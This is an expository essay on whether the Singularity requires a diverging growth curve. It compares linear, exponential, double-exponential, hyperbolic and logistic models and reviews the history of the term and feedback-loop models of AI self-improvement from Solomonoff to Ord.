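# Does the Shape of the Technology Curve Matter for the Singularity?

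## What does it mean for a technology curve to go vertical?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology changes so fast, or minds become so capable, that earlier expectations about the future fail. Writers often explain it with a graph that plots some measure of technology against time. The measure might be computer speed, world economic output or the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The line climbs gently for a long while, then steepens until it seems vertical.

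In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a function goes to infinity. Few forecasters use the word so literally, to mean that technology will reach an infinite level on a particular date. Many mean only that the curve will get extremely steep, and some have no curve in mind at all.

### Level, slope and doubling time

The level, A, is the height of the curve at a given date. The slope, dA/dt, is how much the level rises per unit of time. The growth rate is the slope divided by the level, so a technology that stands at 100 and gains 2.5 units a year has a growth rate of 2.5% a year. The doubling time is how long the level would take to double at its present growth rate. It equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate, or about 28 years at 2.5% a year.

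Slope and growth rate can move in different directions. If a factory installs ten machines a year, the number of machines rises with a constant slope, but its growth rate falls because ten machines are a shrinking share of the total. People see the slope when they look at a graph, while most arguments about acceleration concern the growth rate.

### Five curves

Linear growth, A = A₀ + bt, adds the same amount every year, so its doubling time lengthens as the level rises. Exponential growth, A = A₀e^(gt), multiplies the level by the same factor every year, so its doubling time stays constant.

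In double-exponential growth, A = A₀e^(b(e^(ct) − 1)), the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time halves at regular intervals, approaching zero but never reaching it. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has proposed this kind of pattern. In Sandberg's summary of the idea in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources, which raise the rate of its exponential growth.

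Hyperbolic growth follows A = C/(t* − t), where t* is a fixed date and t* − t is the time left before it. Its doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left and reaches zero at t*. To double the level, the time left has to halve, so each doubling uses up half of the time that remained. With 40 years to go, the next doubling takes 20 years, the one after it 10, then 5, then 2.5. These intervals add up to 40 years however many of them there are, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t*, the divergence date. After ten doublings two weeks remain. After twenty, about 20 minutes remain. (With 40 years left the growth rate is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which implies a doubling time of 28 years. The level in fact doubles in 20 because the rate rises along the way.)

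Logistic, or S-shaped, growth follows A = K/(1 + e^(−s(t − m))), where K is the ceiling and m is the date of the midpoint. The doubling time is almost constant while A is far below the ceiling, and then it lengthens. Once A passes half of K, it never doubles again.

In the table below, all five curves start at level 100 with a slope of 2.5 a year. The numbers are only illustrative. The double-exponential curve's growth rate doubles every ten years, the hyperbola diverges at year 40, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

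| Curve | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 39 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 150 | 175 | 198 | 250 |
| Logistic | 162 | 204 | 247 | 370 |
| Exponential | 165 | 212 | 265 | 448 |
| Double-exponential | 295 | 1,250 | 15,200 | 740 billion |
| Hyperbolic | 200 | 400 | 4,000 | no value |

At year 20 the logistic and exponential curves are less than 2% apart, although the logistic curve is approaching a ceiling. At year 39 the double-exponential curve is almost four times as high as the hyperbola, which overtakes it only in about the last ten weeks before year 40. Both are super-exponential, meaning that they eventually exceed every exponential, but only the hyperbola diverges in finite time.

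The equation dA/dt = kA^r covers several of these cases. The returns exponent r measures how strongly the level of technology speeds its own growth. An exponent of 0 gives a straight line, 1 gives an exponential and 2 gives the simple hyperbola. Between 0 and 1, growth continues forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Sandberg notes in a review of economists' models of knowledge growth that any exponent above 1 produces divergence in finite time, though the date t* can be far off. With a starting growth rate of 2.5% a year, t* is 40 years away for an exponent of 2 and 400 years away for an exponent of 1.1.

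### Three things people call vertical

Sometimes a technology curve looks vertical only because of how it is drawn. On an ordinary graph, any exponential looks flat for most of its length and then shoots up. If a technology doubles every two years, its level ten years before the end of the graph is one thirty-second of its final level, so the last decade takes up 97% of the graph's height. If the graph is extended by thirty years, the section that looked vertical now looks flat and a new steep section appears at the right-hand edge, even though the growth rate never changed. A logarithmic axis, on which equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications, turns the whole curve into a straight line. The writer Kevin Kelly has raised this sort of objection to Singularity graphs.

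Growth is near-vertical when very large changes fit into a time that is short by human standards, though the level remains finite at every date. A plain exponential can qualify. A technology that doubled every week would grow more than four-quadrillion-fold in a year, at a constant growth rate and with no divergence date. Popular definitions mostly describe something of this kind. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) includes Kurzweil's, a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and Kelly's, in which the next five minutes bring more change than the last million years. The futurist John Smart allows for self-improvement that is "effectively instantaneous", by which he means from our perspective. That qualification matters because six months is a short time for a legislature but a long time for a computer.

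Divergence, by contrast, is a property of a formula. A diverging curve passes every finite level before t*, and at t* the formula has no finite value. Steepness alone does not make a curve diverge, since the technology that doubles weekly still has a finite level on every date. A diverging curve can also grow slowly at first, as the hyperbola in the table does, starting at 2.5% a year. Chislenko (1998), announcing a magazine's discussion of the Singularity, asked whether the world's development would reach "an infinite speed" around 2030 or "just" speed up beyond human comprehension.

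### How the word changed its meaning

*John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, contains the earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster, as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, which is wilder than going to infinity as a hyperbola does. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, with no curve and no date, and readers cannot tell whether the term was meant technically.

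Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" and took the image from physics. In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni* (excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry), Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Vinge was complaining partly as a novelist, writing that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

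Extrapolation breaks down here because of a new kind of mind. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of normal progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. Faster progress would be a consequence of greater intelligence, and would include the creation of still greater intelligence on a still shorter time scale. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, also pointed out that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there has to be infinite.

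Other writers emphasize the speed of change. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, a character describes the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. The character is describing near-vertical growth and doesn't mention superhuman minds.

A letter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and the Singularity, describes how infinity came back into the discussion. The programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* published it in March 2000, and Yudkowsky (2001) reposted it online in *Re: What is the singularity?* After Vinge, people tried to calculate a date for the Singularity. The best-known attempt compared Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, with an estimate of the brain's processing power, and arrived at 2035. Others projected when engineers would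 work with individual atoms, or when life expectancy would rise by more than a year per year.

Some people, including Yudkowsky, speculated half-seriously about what would happen once AIs did the research. If computing speed doubles every two years and the researchers run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals halve each time, as they do on a hyperbola, and add up to four years, counting the first two.

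According to Yudkowsky, the dated projections and the runaway series then merged, until any futuristic graph that went to infinity seemed to be about the Singularity. One example was world population, which fit a hyperbola much better than an exponential. The hyperbola went to infinity in 2029, but the fit had nothing to do with enhanced intelligence.

Yudkowsky was a party to the dispute and wrote the letter to insist that "singularity" really meant greater-than-human intelligence and the failure of prediction that follows. The letter also credits Vinge with first using the term in futurism, 25 years after Ulam's obituary. Still, its explanation of how two unrelated infinities got mixed up is convincing.

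### Bostrom's three claims and Sandberg's nine meanings

Two years before that letter appeared, the economist Robin Hanson had tried to get people to examine one version of the idea at a time. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and thirteen did. One was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity and Predictability*, distinguished three claims that went under the same name:

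- Verticality: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: someone creates artificial intelligence of superhuman ability.
- Unpredictability: beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

"Extremely fast" growth is near-vertical, and Bostrom's definition of verticality does not require growth to be infinite. Each claim can also hold without the others. Sandberg describes a simple model of superintelligence without verticality, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises along a straight line. The machines spend a long time far below the human range, where people barely notice their progress, and then cross that range and keep going. Onlookers see a sudden jump, even though machine intelligence has risen at a constant rate.

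For the reverse case, Bostrom imagined that nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, might arrive before superintelligence. Progress would then be very fast by today's standards, but designing complicated products would still spread the change over several years, and Bostrom would not have called this a Singularity. Factories that copied themselves every month from a familiar design would be a clearer example of verticality alone. In principle, unpredictability requires neither speed nor superhuman minds, because small surprises can compound over many generations until early forecasts are useless.

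Bostrom doubted that unpredictability would follow even if the other two claims were true. A superintelligence would probably spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing agents would probably obey some economic logic. Its makers' values would also help predict its actions. Bostrom also objected on practical grounds that if nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to steer towards a good one.

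Verticality and superintelligence are logically separate claims, but Vinge thought they were causally linked. In a reply that Hanson quoted and criticised, he called verticality a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He argued that humans adapt several orders of magnitude faster than natural selection allows because they can test a change in their heads instead of living it out. Machines that run such simulations even faster could give progress "the appearance of 'Verticality' over the human phase".

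Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster, and objected that this doesn't fit the historical record well. Growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years in which brains got no faster, and computers had sped up enormously over the twentieth century without much effect on growth. The second half of the objection is weaker, because computers may have done too small a share of the world's thinking for their speed to affect growth much.

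By the time of Sandberg's survey, written for a 2010 workshop, the meanings of "singularity" had grown to nine, and they differ in what curve, if any, they require. "Accelerating change" needs exponential growth or faster. "Self-improving technology" and "intelligence explosion" describe feedback loops, whose curves depend on how strong the loop is. "Emergence of superintelligence" and "prediction horizon" correspond to two of Bostrom's claims and specify no curve. "Phase transition", a shift to a new form of organisation, such as humanity giving way to its successors, also specifies none. In a "complexity disaster", growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability until a crisis forces the system to behave differently. The "inflexion point" is the middle of a logistic curve, where progress begins to slow.

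That leaves "infinite progress", in which the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time. It is the only one of the nine whose definition requires a divergence, and Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who found it plausible. The possible exception was the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory places infinite information at the final moment of a collapsing universe.

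## Must the curve reach infinity for the Singularity to happen?

Some people dismiss the Singularity because nothing in nature becomes infinite. Sandberg complains that the word itself has misled them. They assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so they ignore the idea as unphysical. But a forecaster can give up the infinity and keep the forecast, by the following argument:

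1. The Singularity happens when the level of technology, or the speed of its change, crosses some finite threshold.
2. A near-vertical curve crosses that threshold while it is still finite. If the curve also diverges, the crossing comes before the divergence date.
3. Nothing that the formula gives after the crossing can undo it.
4. So it is irrelevant to the Singularity whether the formula later gives infinity.

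A diverging curve by definition passes every finite level before t*, but a curve that never diverges can reach a high level almost as soon. For example, a simple hyperbola that starts at level 1 with an initial growth rate of 50% a year follows the equation dA/dt = 0.5A². It diverges after two years and reaches level 1,000 about 17 hours before that. Adding a ceiling of 10,000 changes the equation to dA/dt = 0.5A²(1 − A/10,000). The new curve never diverges, but it reaches 1,000 only about twelve hours later than the original.

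The argument works only if growth stays fast until the threshold, and we cannot settle whether it would with mathematics. If the same curve had a ceiling of 500, it would never reach a threshold of 1,000. The argument also requires a definition of the threshold, and it matters a good deal whether that is a level or a speed.

### Which writers have meant infinity?

A few writers put infinity into the definition. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, an introduction to a movement that wanted to bring about the Singularity, Worley noted that the gaps between language, the printing press, the computer and the Internet had kept shrinking. Worley extrapolated this trend to "the time when technology progresses infinitely fast". The proposed mechanism was the runaway series of processor doublings from Yudkowsky's letter, with an AI designing its own processors. But Worley then called this too simple, and also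 described the Singularity as a turning point, like a horizon that one can cross. A turning point does not require infinitely fast progress, though Worley did not draw that conclusion.

Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) used much the same halving series and ended it with computing power going to infinity. In September 1998 Hanson quoted the passage on a mailing list and criticised it, though he called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Yudkowsky replied that the passage only illustrated positive feedback, and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever.

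In the reply, Yudkowsky also asked doubters whether they would accept that in a million or a billion years the world would look to us as if it had gone through a Singularity, judged by how unknowable it was and not by how fast it had changed. He argued that anyone who says yes believes the event is possible and merely expects it to happen at a comfortable speed.

Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998) is the clearest early statement that a finite process is enough for a Singularity. It describes an AI that improves itself, with each gain in intelligence producing enough extra efficiency and computing power to bring about the next. Opinions differ on whether this reaction continues forever, reaches infinity in a finite time, or dies out at a level "unimaginably far above human intelligence". Yudkowsky required at least that last outcome for a "Singularity Point", and called anything less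 an "Inflexion Point". He forecast a bottleneck followed by a sharp jump that would rapidly pass humanity and then halt. He has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete, so the essay is evidence of where the argument came from but not of his later views.

Vinge (2005) said in a talk that the Singularity does not require infinity. He looked for comparable events in the past and considered the printing press, agriculture and fire, but thought the closest analogy was perhaps the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom. That change put one species far beyond the others without any quantity becoming infinite.

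Kurzweil's version of the Singularity depends on how growth would look to the people living through it. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book on the subject, Kurzweil predicted that before the middle of the century technology's growth would be "so steep as to appear essentially vertical" to humans who had not enhanced themselves, though the growth rates would still be finite. The book's *Epilogue* (2005) also gives a finite endpoint of about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second for the whole universe.

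Kelly objected that an exponential curve has no special point on it. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that outsiders cannot easily see past, and had never referred to a point of infinity. Kurzweil wrote that densities there are finite, merely high enough to block the view, and concluded, "So discussions of infinity are not relevant."

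Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but gave an example of why a particular stretch can still matter. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million computers to 20, 40 and 80 million. This later stretch changed the world, though both have the same slope on a logarithmic graph.

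Kurzweil used a finite threshold, but he had to set it using something other than the curve, because nothing in the shape of an exponential marks the level at which it becomes transformative. For computer hardware he used the human brain, and his estimates of the computing power needed to simulate all its regions ran from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If computing power doubles every year, that hundredfold range spans between six and seven years. Software is a further uncertainty, which Kurzweil analysed separately.

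### What a model with an infinity in it can still tell us

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that help build their successors, doubts that anyone in the field really expects the quantity in a diverging model to become infinite. Modellers typically expect the model to stop matching reality at some point before t*, when the curve would reach infinity. A hyperbola may be accurate for only a short time, but in that time the level can rise by many orders of magnitude. Ord counts the hyperbola as a successful model if it predicts the rise much better than an exponential does and explains why the rise is so fast.

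Some economists have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same infinity and rejected models that produce it. Sandberg found that published models of economic growth usually use equations chosen to exclude explosive behaviour, and quotes one paper that states as a principle that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg objects that a highly simplified model of a complex process need not hold for all time, and can fit the present and the near future even if something it left out later makes it fail. I see no good answer to this objection, since the economists' standard would also rule out an exponential model of bacteria in a dish.

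In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) imagined a machine that takes two years to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Each successor also takes two years to produce the next, but by its own faster clock, so the calendar intervals halve as they do in Yudkowsky's series. Within four years there would be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would have passed every finite level. Chalmers thought such a process would truly deserve the name "singularity", but that the laws of physics rule it out. Human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits, however, so speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range in a fairly short time. Chalmers found the name "not altogether inappropriate" for that outcome.

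The example takes many generations to produce much intelligence. After ten generations the machines are about a thousand times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. A tenfold gain in intelligence takes 25 generations, and by then the machines are 34 million times as fast and finish two years of design work in two seconds. No factory makes chips that quickly. If no generation can take less than a month, the divergence disappears and the tenfold gain arrives after about five and a half years instead of four. The threshold argument still holds, since the machines still cross the threshold.

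### Four curves to the same threshold

Shape matters more when there are two thresholds. Suppose four technologies start at level 1, each with an initial growth rate of 50% a year. After t years, the linear one is at level 1 + t/2, the exponential at e^(t/2), the double-exponential at exp(e^(t/2) − 1) and the hyperbolic at 1/(1 − t/2). Suppose also that people first notice something unusual at level 10 and that the world changes drastically at level 1,000.

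| Curve | Reaches 10 | Reaches 1,000 | Time between | Reaches 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 years | 1,998 years | 1,980 years | 2 million years |
| Exponential | 4.6 years | 13.8 years | 9.2 years | 27.6 years |
| Double-exponential | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 21 months | 5.4 years |
| Hyperbolic | 1.8 years | 1.998 years | 72 days | 1.999998 years |

All four curves reach 1,000, but only one ever reaches infinity, so the argument is right that the Singularity doesn't require an infinite value. But people who start preparing at level 10 have nine years before the exponential reaches 1,000 and ten weeks before the hyperbola does.

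Earlier warning is possible but requires good measurements. After one year the four levels are 1.5, 1.65, 1.91 and 2. The double-exponential and the hyperbola are then less than 5% apart, a difference that a rough index of technology could easily miss, even though they reach 1,000 more than two years apart. An observer can learn more from growth rates, because the hyperbola's doubles from 50% to 100% in that first year while the exponential's stays constant.

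Vinge cared about this difference even though he dismissed infinity. His 2005 talk contrasted a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, with a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff, but thought a hard one would be more like an avalanche or an earthquake, and quite possibly beyond any rational planning. The hyperbola in the table takes 72 days to go from 10 to 1,000, which is neither soft nor hard by these definitions. But it climbs from about 150 to 1,000 in the last 100 hours of that period, so a person who noticed nothing until then would experience a hard takeoff.

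The curve's shape also determines whether superintelligence or extreme speed comes first. Here, a level of 1,000 represents superintelligence, and a doubling time of one month represents what Bostrom called verticality. The hyperbola reaches verticality first, at a level of only about 17, and superintelligence follows within weeks. The double-exponential reaches superintelligence first and verticality a year and a half later, at a level of about 6 million. The exponential reaches superintelligence but never verticality, because its doubling time stays at 17 months.

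Competition between developers also depends on the curve's shape. Ord warns that if AI systems speed up AI research, the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind could widen, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. On an exponential curve, the ratio between them would stay constant. When the leader is at 1,000, a rival following the same curve three months behind would be at about 880 on the exponential, about 395 on the double-exponential, and 8 on the hyperbola.

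Finally, a diverging curve can give a forecaster a date even when the threshold is unknown. Raising the threshold from level 1,000 to level 1 million delays the drastic change by almost 14 years on the exponential, 15 months on the double-exponential, and less than a day on the hyperbola. This makes t* useful even if nothing ever becomes infinite. Ord compares such dates to the singularities in physical models, which physicists often read as signs that new behaviour must take over. By t*, either the technology has crossed the threshold or the formula has stopped being true, whereas an exponential gives no such deadline.

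However, the date is less precise than it seems, because it depends on the measured growth rate. If the hyperbola's initial growth rate is 40% rather than 50%, it diverges after two and a half years instead of two. Measurement errors of that size are common, and this one shifts the date by six months, while not knowing the threshold shifts it by hours. The date is also useless if the curve isn't a hyperbola.

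### Is "Singularity" then only a name for superintelligence?

The threshold argument can apply too broadly. If the threshold is just a level of machine intelligence, even the straight line in the table leads to a Singularity, in 1,998 years, and few people would call that a Singularity. A critic can say that a Singularity without a vertical curve is just the arrival of superintelligence, and that the extra name suggests a soaring curve that nobody has defended. According to Sandberg, some critics would rather avoid the term altogether.

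Several philosophical definitions are open to this criticism. Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as predicting a sharp break in history, after which humanity's future would depend mainly on its dealings with artificial agents, but he specifies no rate of change. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of the word, in which ever-faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He takes the core sense to lie between these, with machines designing more intelligent machines, which design better ones, whether or not the process speeds up or diverges.

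Even so, in Chalmers's formal argument, human-level AI leads to AI more intelligent than any human "soon after", and that leads to superintelligence soon after that. He stipulated that "soon after" meant within decades, and thought that within years would not be unreasonable. A machine intelligence that rose along the straight line would take 1,980 years to get from 10 to 1,000, which is too slow to meet this condition, but one that followed the exponential would meet it without diverging or changing its growth rate.

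I think the critic is right that "Singularity" needs some condition on speed if it is to add anything to "superintelligence". The condition can be finite, such as a transition within ten years or a doubling time of a month. People can drop the condition, but then they cannot infer a date or a sudden onset from the curve and have to argue for both separately. Yudkowsky's question about the distant future shows why the condition matters, since Hanson could have agreed that the world would be unrecognisable in a billion years without changing his forecasts for the next fifty.

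## Which feedback loops make a curve diverge?

A curve diverges when growth speeds up further growth strongly enough. Early writers on the Singularity mostly had one feedback loop in mind, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. Whether this loop leads to divergence depends on how quickly the research gets harder and how long each cycle takes.

### The halving series

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with the halving series, in which doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, but Solomonoff's own calculation was different.

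Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started with a price of computing that halved every four years, and assumed that the rate of this fall was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once artificial researchers matched human ones in total capacity, the price would halve every two years. In the model, c is the combined size of the human and artificial research community, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Both c and x start at 1.

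dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

In the first equation, the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper, and in the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. The constant 0.1733 makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Together the equations give dc/dt = R + 0.0866(c² − 1), and the c² term makes the community diverge for any positive R.

With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as all the human computer scientists have, and the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes 21.51 years. The hundredfold cut delays this by only about 17 years because computing keeps getting cheaper.

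Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but $100 million forty years later, after prices had fallen a thousandfold. From that point, spending $10 million a year would lead to infinity in about 11 years. Solomonoff considered infinity too high and instead estimated at least hundredfold growth over those 11 years. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations break down near that point. He least trusted the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since each past stretch of progress had needed a radically new technology.

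The halving series appears in an argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for futurists. Yudkowsky had written that smarter beings are better at inventing still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". Hanson objected that this depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter scales with intelligence, since the task might get harder so fast that smarter beings take longer over each improvement. On 16 November 1996 Yudkowsky answered that computing power doubles every two subjective years (two years of the researchers' own thinking time), and so reaches infinity four years after computers match human researchers. He wrote that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law", however steeply the difficulty rises.

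Hanson replied the next day that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still needed an argument for the claim about subjective years. Hanson was right, because saying that every doubling takes two subjective years means assuming that doublings never get harder, which was the point in dispute.

If each doubling of speed instead takes m times as much research as the one before, it takes m/2 times as much calendar time, because the researchers are twice as fast. The last column of the table gives the corresponding returns exponent, r = 2 − log₂m.

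| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Successive doublings take | All doublings fit into | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months | 4 years | 2 |
| 1.5 times as much | 2 years, 18 months, 13.5 months | 8 years | 1.42 |
| Twice as much | 2 years, 2 years, 2 years | no finite period | 1 |
| 3 times as much | 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years | no finite period | 0.42 |

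If each doubling takes 50% more research than the last, the curve still diverges, only later. If each takes twice as much, growth is exponential. If each takes more than twice as much, the doublings take longer and longer, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

William Kitchen, another subscriber to the list, told Yudkowsky that computers were already helping to design their successors. Engineers used them to lay out circuits, simulate chips and manage the data, and there were more engineers than before. The doubling time had stayed roughly constant anyway, so Kitchen expected that intelligent machines would perhaps shorten it but that it would still be constant. In the table's terms, he was guessing that m is about 2.

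When Hanson returned to the subject in 1998, he similarly believed that the pace of hardware doublings had not risen in proportion to the number of people working on hardware, though he asked the list for figures. No one would expect the pace to double next year if that number did.

This evidence is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, doubling the number of researchers leads to some duplicated work, while doubling the speed of the same researchers need not. Second, the computers of the time did little of the thinking. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from ten years earlier or ten years later, and doubted that either would change the pace of Moore's law nearly as much as it changed their computing speed. A feedback loop that depends on human thinking can be weak even if one without that dependence would be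 strong.

### Solving the growth equation

The table's threshold at r = 1 follows from the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r. Collecting the A's on one side gives A^(−r) dA = k dt, and integrating from the starting level A₀ gives

(A₀^(1−r) − A^(1−r))/(r − 1) = kt.

If r is above 1, the exponent 1 − r is negative, so A^(1−r) shrinks to zero as A goes to infinity. The left-hand side then approaches a finite limit, and the time at which A becomes infinite is

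t* = A₀^(1−r)/(k(r − 1)).

If r is below 1, A^(1−r) grows without limit as A increases, and so does the time needed to reach A. If r is above 1, the formula for t* simplifies to t* = 1/(g(r − 1)), where g = kA₀^(r−1) is the initial growth rate. The divergence date therefore depends on how fast the technology is growing now and on how far r exceeds 1.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives an example in which processor performance stands in for machine intelligence and doubles every 18 months. Human engineers start out a hundred times as intelligent as the machines. After about ten years of exponential growth, the machines catch up and take over the engineering. With r then equal to 2 and an initial growth rate of 46% a year, machine intelligence becomes infinite after another 1/0.46, or about 2.2, years.

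Kendiukhov meant these numbers only as an illustration, and the last one depends heavily on r. With the same growth rate at the handover, an exponent of 1.5 gives 4.3 years, 1.1 gives 22 years and 1.01 gives 216. Growth in the ten years before the handover doesn't help to choose between these exponents, because the human engineers' intelligence is constant and the machines therefore improve exponentially whatever the exponent will be later. Kendiukhov suggests watching for growth that speeds up before the machines reach parity, as they take over parts of the work.

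### Super-exponential growth that never diverges

Feedback doesn't have to follow a power of A. In general, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Climbing a small distance dA at speed f(A) takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

The curve diverges if and only if this integral is finite. For powers of A, the threshold is again an exponent of 1, and every super-exponential curve diverges. Some other functions produce super-exponential curves that don't diverge.

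With f(A) = A ln A, growth is super-exponential but the curve does not diverge. The growth rate is ln A, which rises without limit. If A starts at e (about 2.72), the time to reach level A is ln(ln A) years. This is 5.4 years for a level of 10¹⁰⁰, and it has no upper bound, so the level is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, the time becomes 1 − 1/ln A years, which is always less than one year, so the curve diverges.

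Ord shows that infinitely many such functions lie between exponential growth and divergence. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) turns a double exponential into a triple one, and multiplying by the next logarithm makes it quadruple. None of these curves diverges, but raising the last factor to any power greater than 1 makes the curve diverge.

Measuring f over a finite range can't settle whether a curve diverges, because the integral runs to infinity. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the level would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. A forecaster who knew only the power-law equation would mistake this growth for a hyperbola.

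The roboticist Hans Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed about which equation suits technology. Moravec had published a diverging model in 1999, though according to Kendiukhov he thought the assumptions that led to the divergence too optimistic. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced that model with a cleaner one. He had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a divergence, so he wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and looked at what happened as it approached 1. Starting from level 1, the solution is

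x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n,

which diverges at t = n. As n grows, the divergence moves further into the future and the curve approaches e^t, but for any finite n the divergence remains.

At first the two curves are hard to tell apart. With n = 10, which gives an exponent of 1.1, Moravec's curve reaches 2.87 at t = 1 and the exponential reaches 2.72. At t = 2 they are at 9.3 and 7.4, and at t = 5 they are at 1,024 and 148. By t = 9 Moravec's curve is at ten billion and the exponential is at about 8,100. An observer at t = 1 would have to detect a 5% difference in level, or a growth rate that had risen by a ninth, to know that Moravec's curve would diverge in nine years.

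Kurzweil preferred A log A as the feedback term. Ord recounts that in a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil said it is hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Kurzweil also thought long-run data already showed double-exponential growth. The first reason is as weak as the economists' objection to models that reach infinity, but Kurzweil also offered a mechanism, which Ord arrived at independently. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because colleagues help each other a little, total progress is proportional to A log A.

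Moravec tried an equation similar to Kurzweil's and got "vastly fast double exponential, but without a singularity". When he squared the logarithmic factor, he got a singularity again. Neither man had a measurement that could distinguish between these cases. The table compares them, with every curve starting at level 1 and initially growing at 100% a year.

| dx/dt | Curve | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches 1 million | Diverges |
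|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | e^t | 6.9 years | 13.8 years | never |
| x^1.1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | 5.0 years | 7.5 years | year 10 |
| x(1 + ln x) | exp(e^t − 1) | 2.1 years | 2.7 years | never |
| x(1 + ln x)² | exp(t/(1 − t)) | 0.87 years | 0.93 years | year 1 |
| x² | 1/(1 − t) | 0.999 years | 0.999999 years | year 1 |

The double exponential never diverges, but it reaches a million almost five years before the curve with exponent 1.1, which does diverge. The diverging curve overtakes it only in the last instant before year 10, when both are above 10^9,565. No physical quantity comes near that number, so for any real technology the double exponential would be the more explosive curve.

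### Where the exponent comes from

Economists who study research have a standard equation for how it builds on itself, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the researchers raises their output by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6. The exponent β, which is positive, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate keeps falling. Jones attributed the steady growth of the real economy to the growing number of researchers.

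AI changes what limits L. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power devoted to it, C, times the efficiency with which AI software uses that power. Recent work by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which Ord builds on, takes A to be that efficiency. Then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

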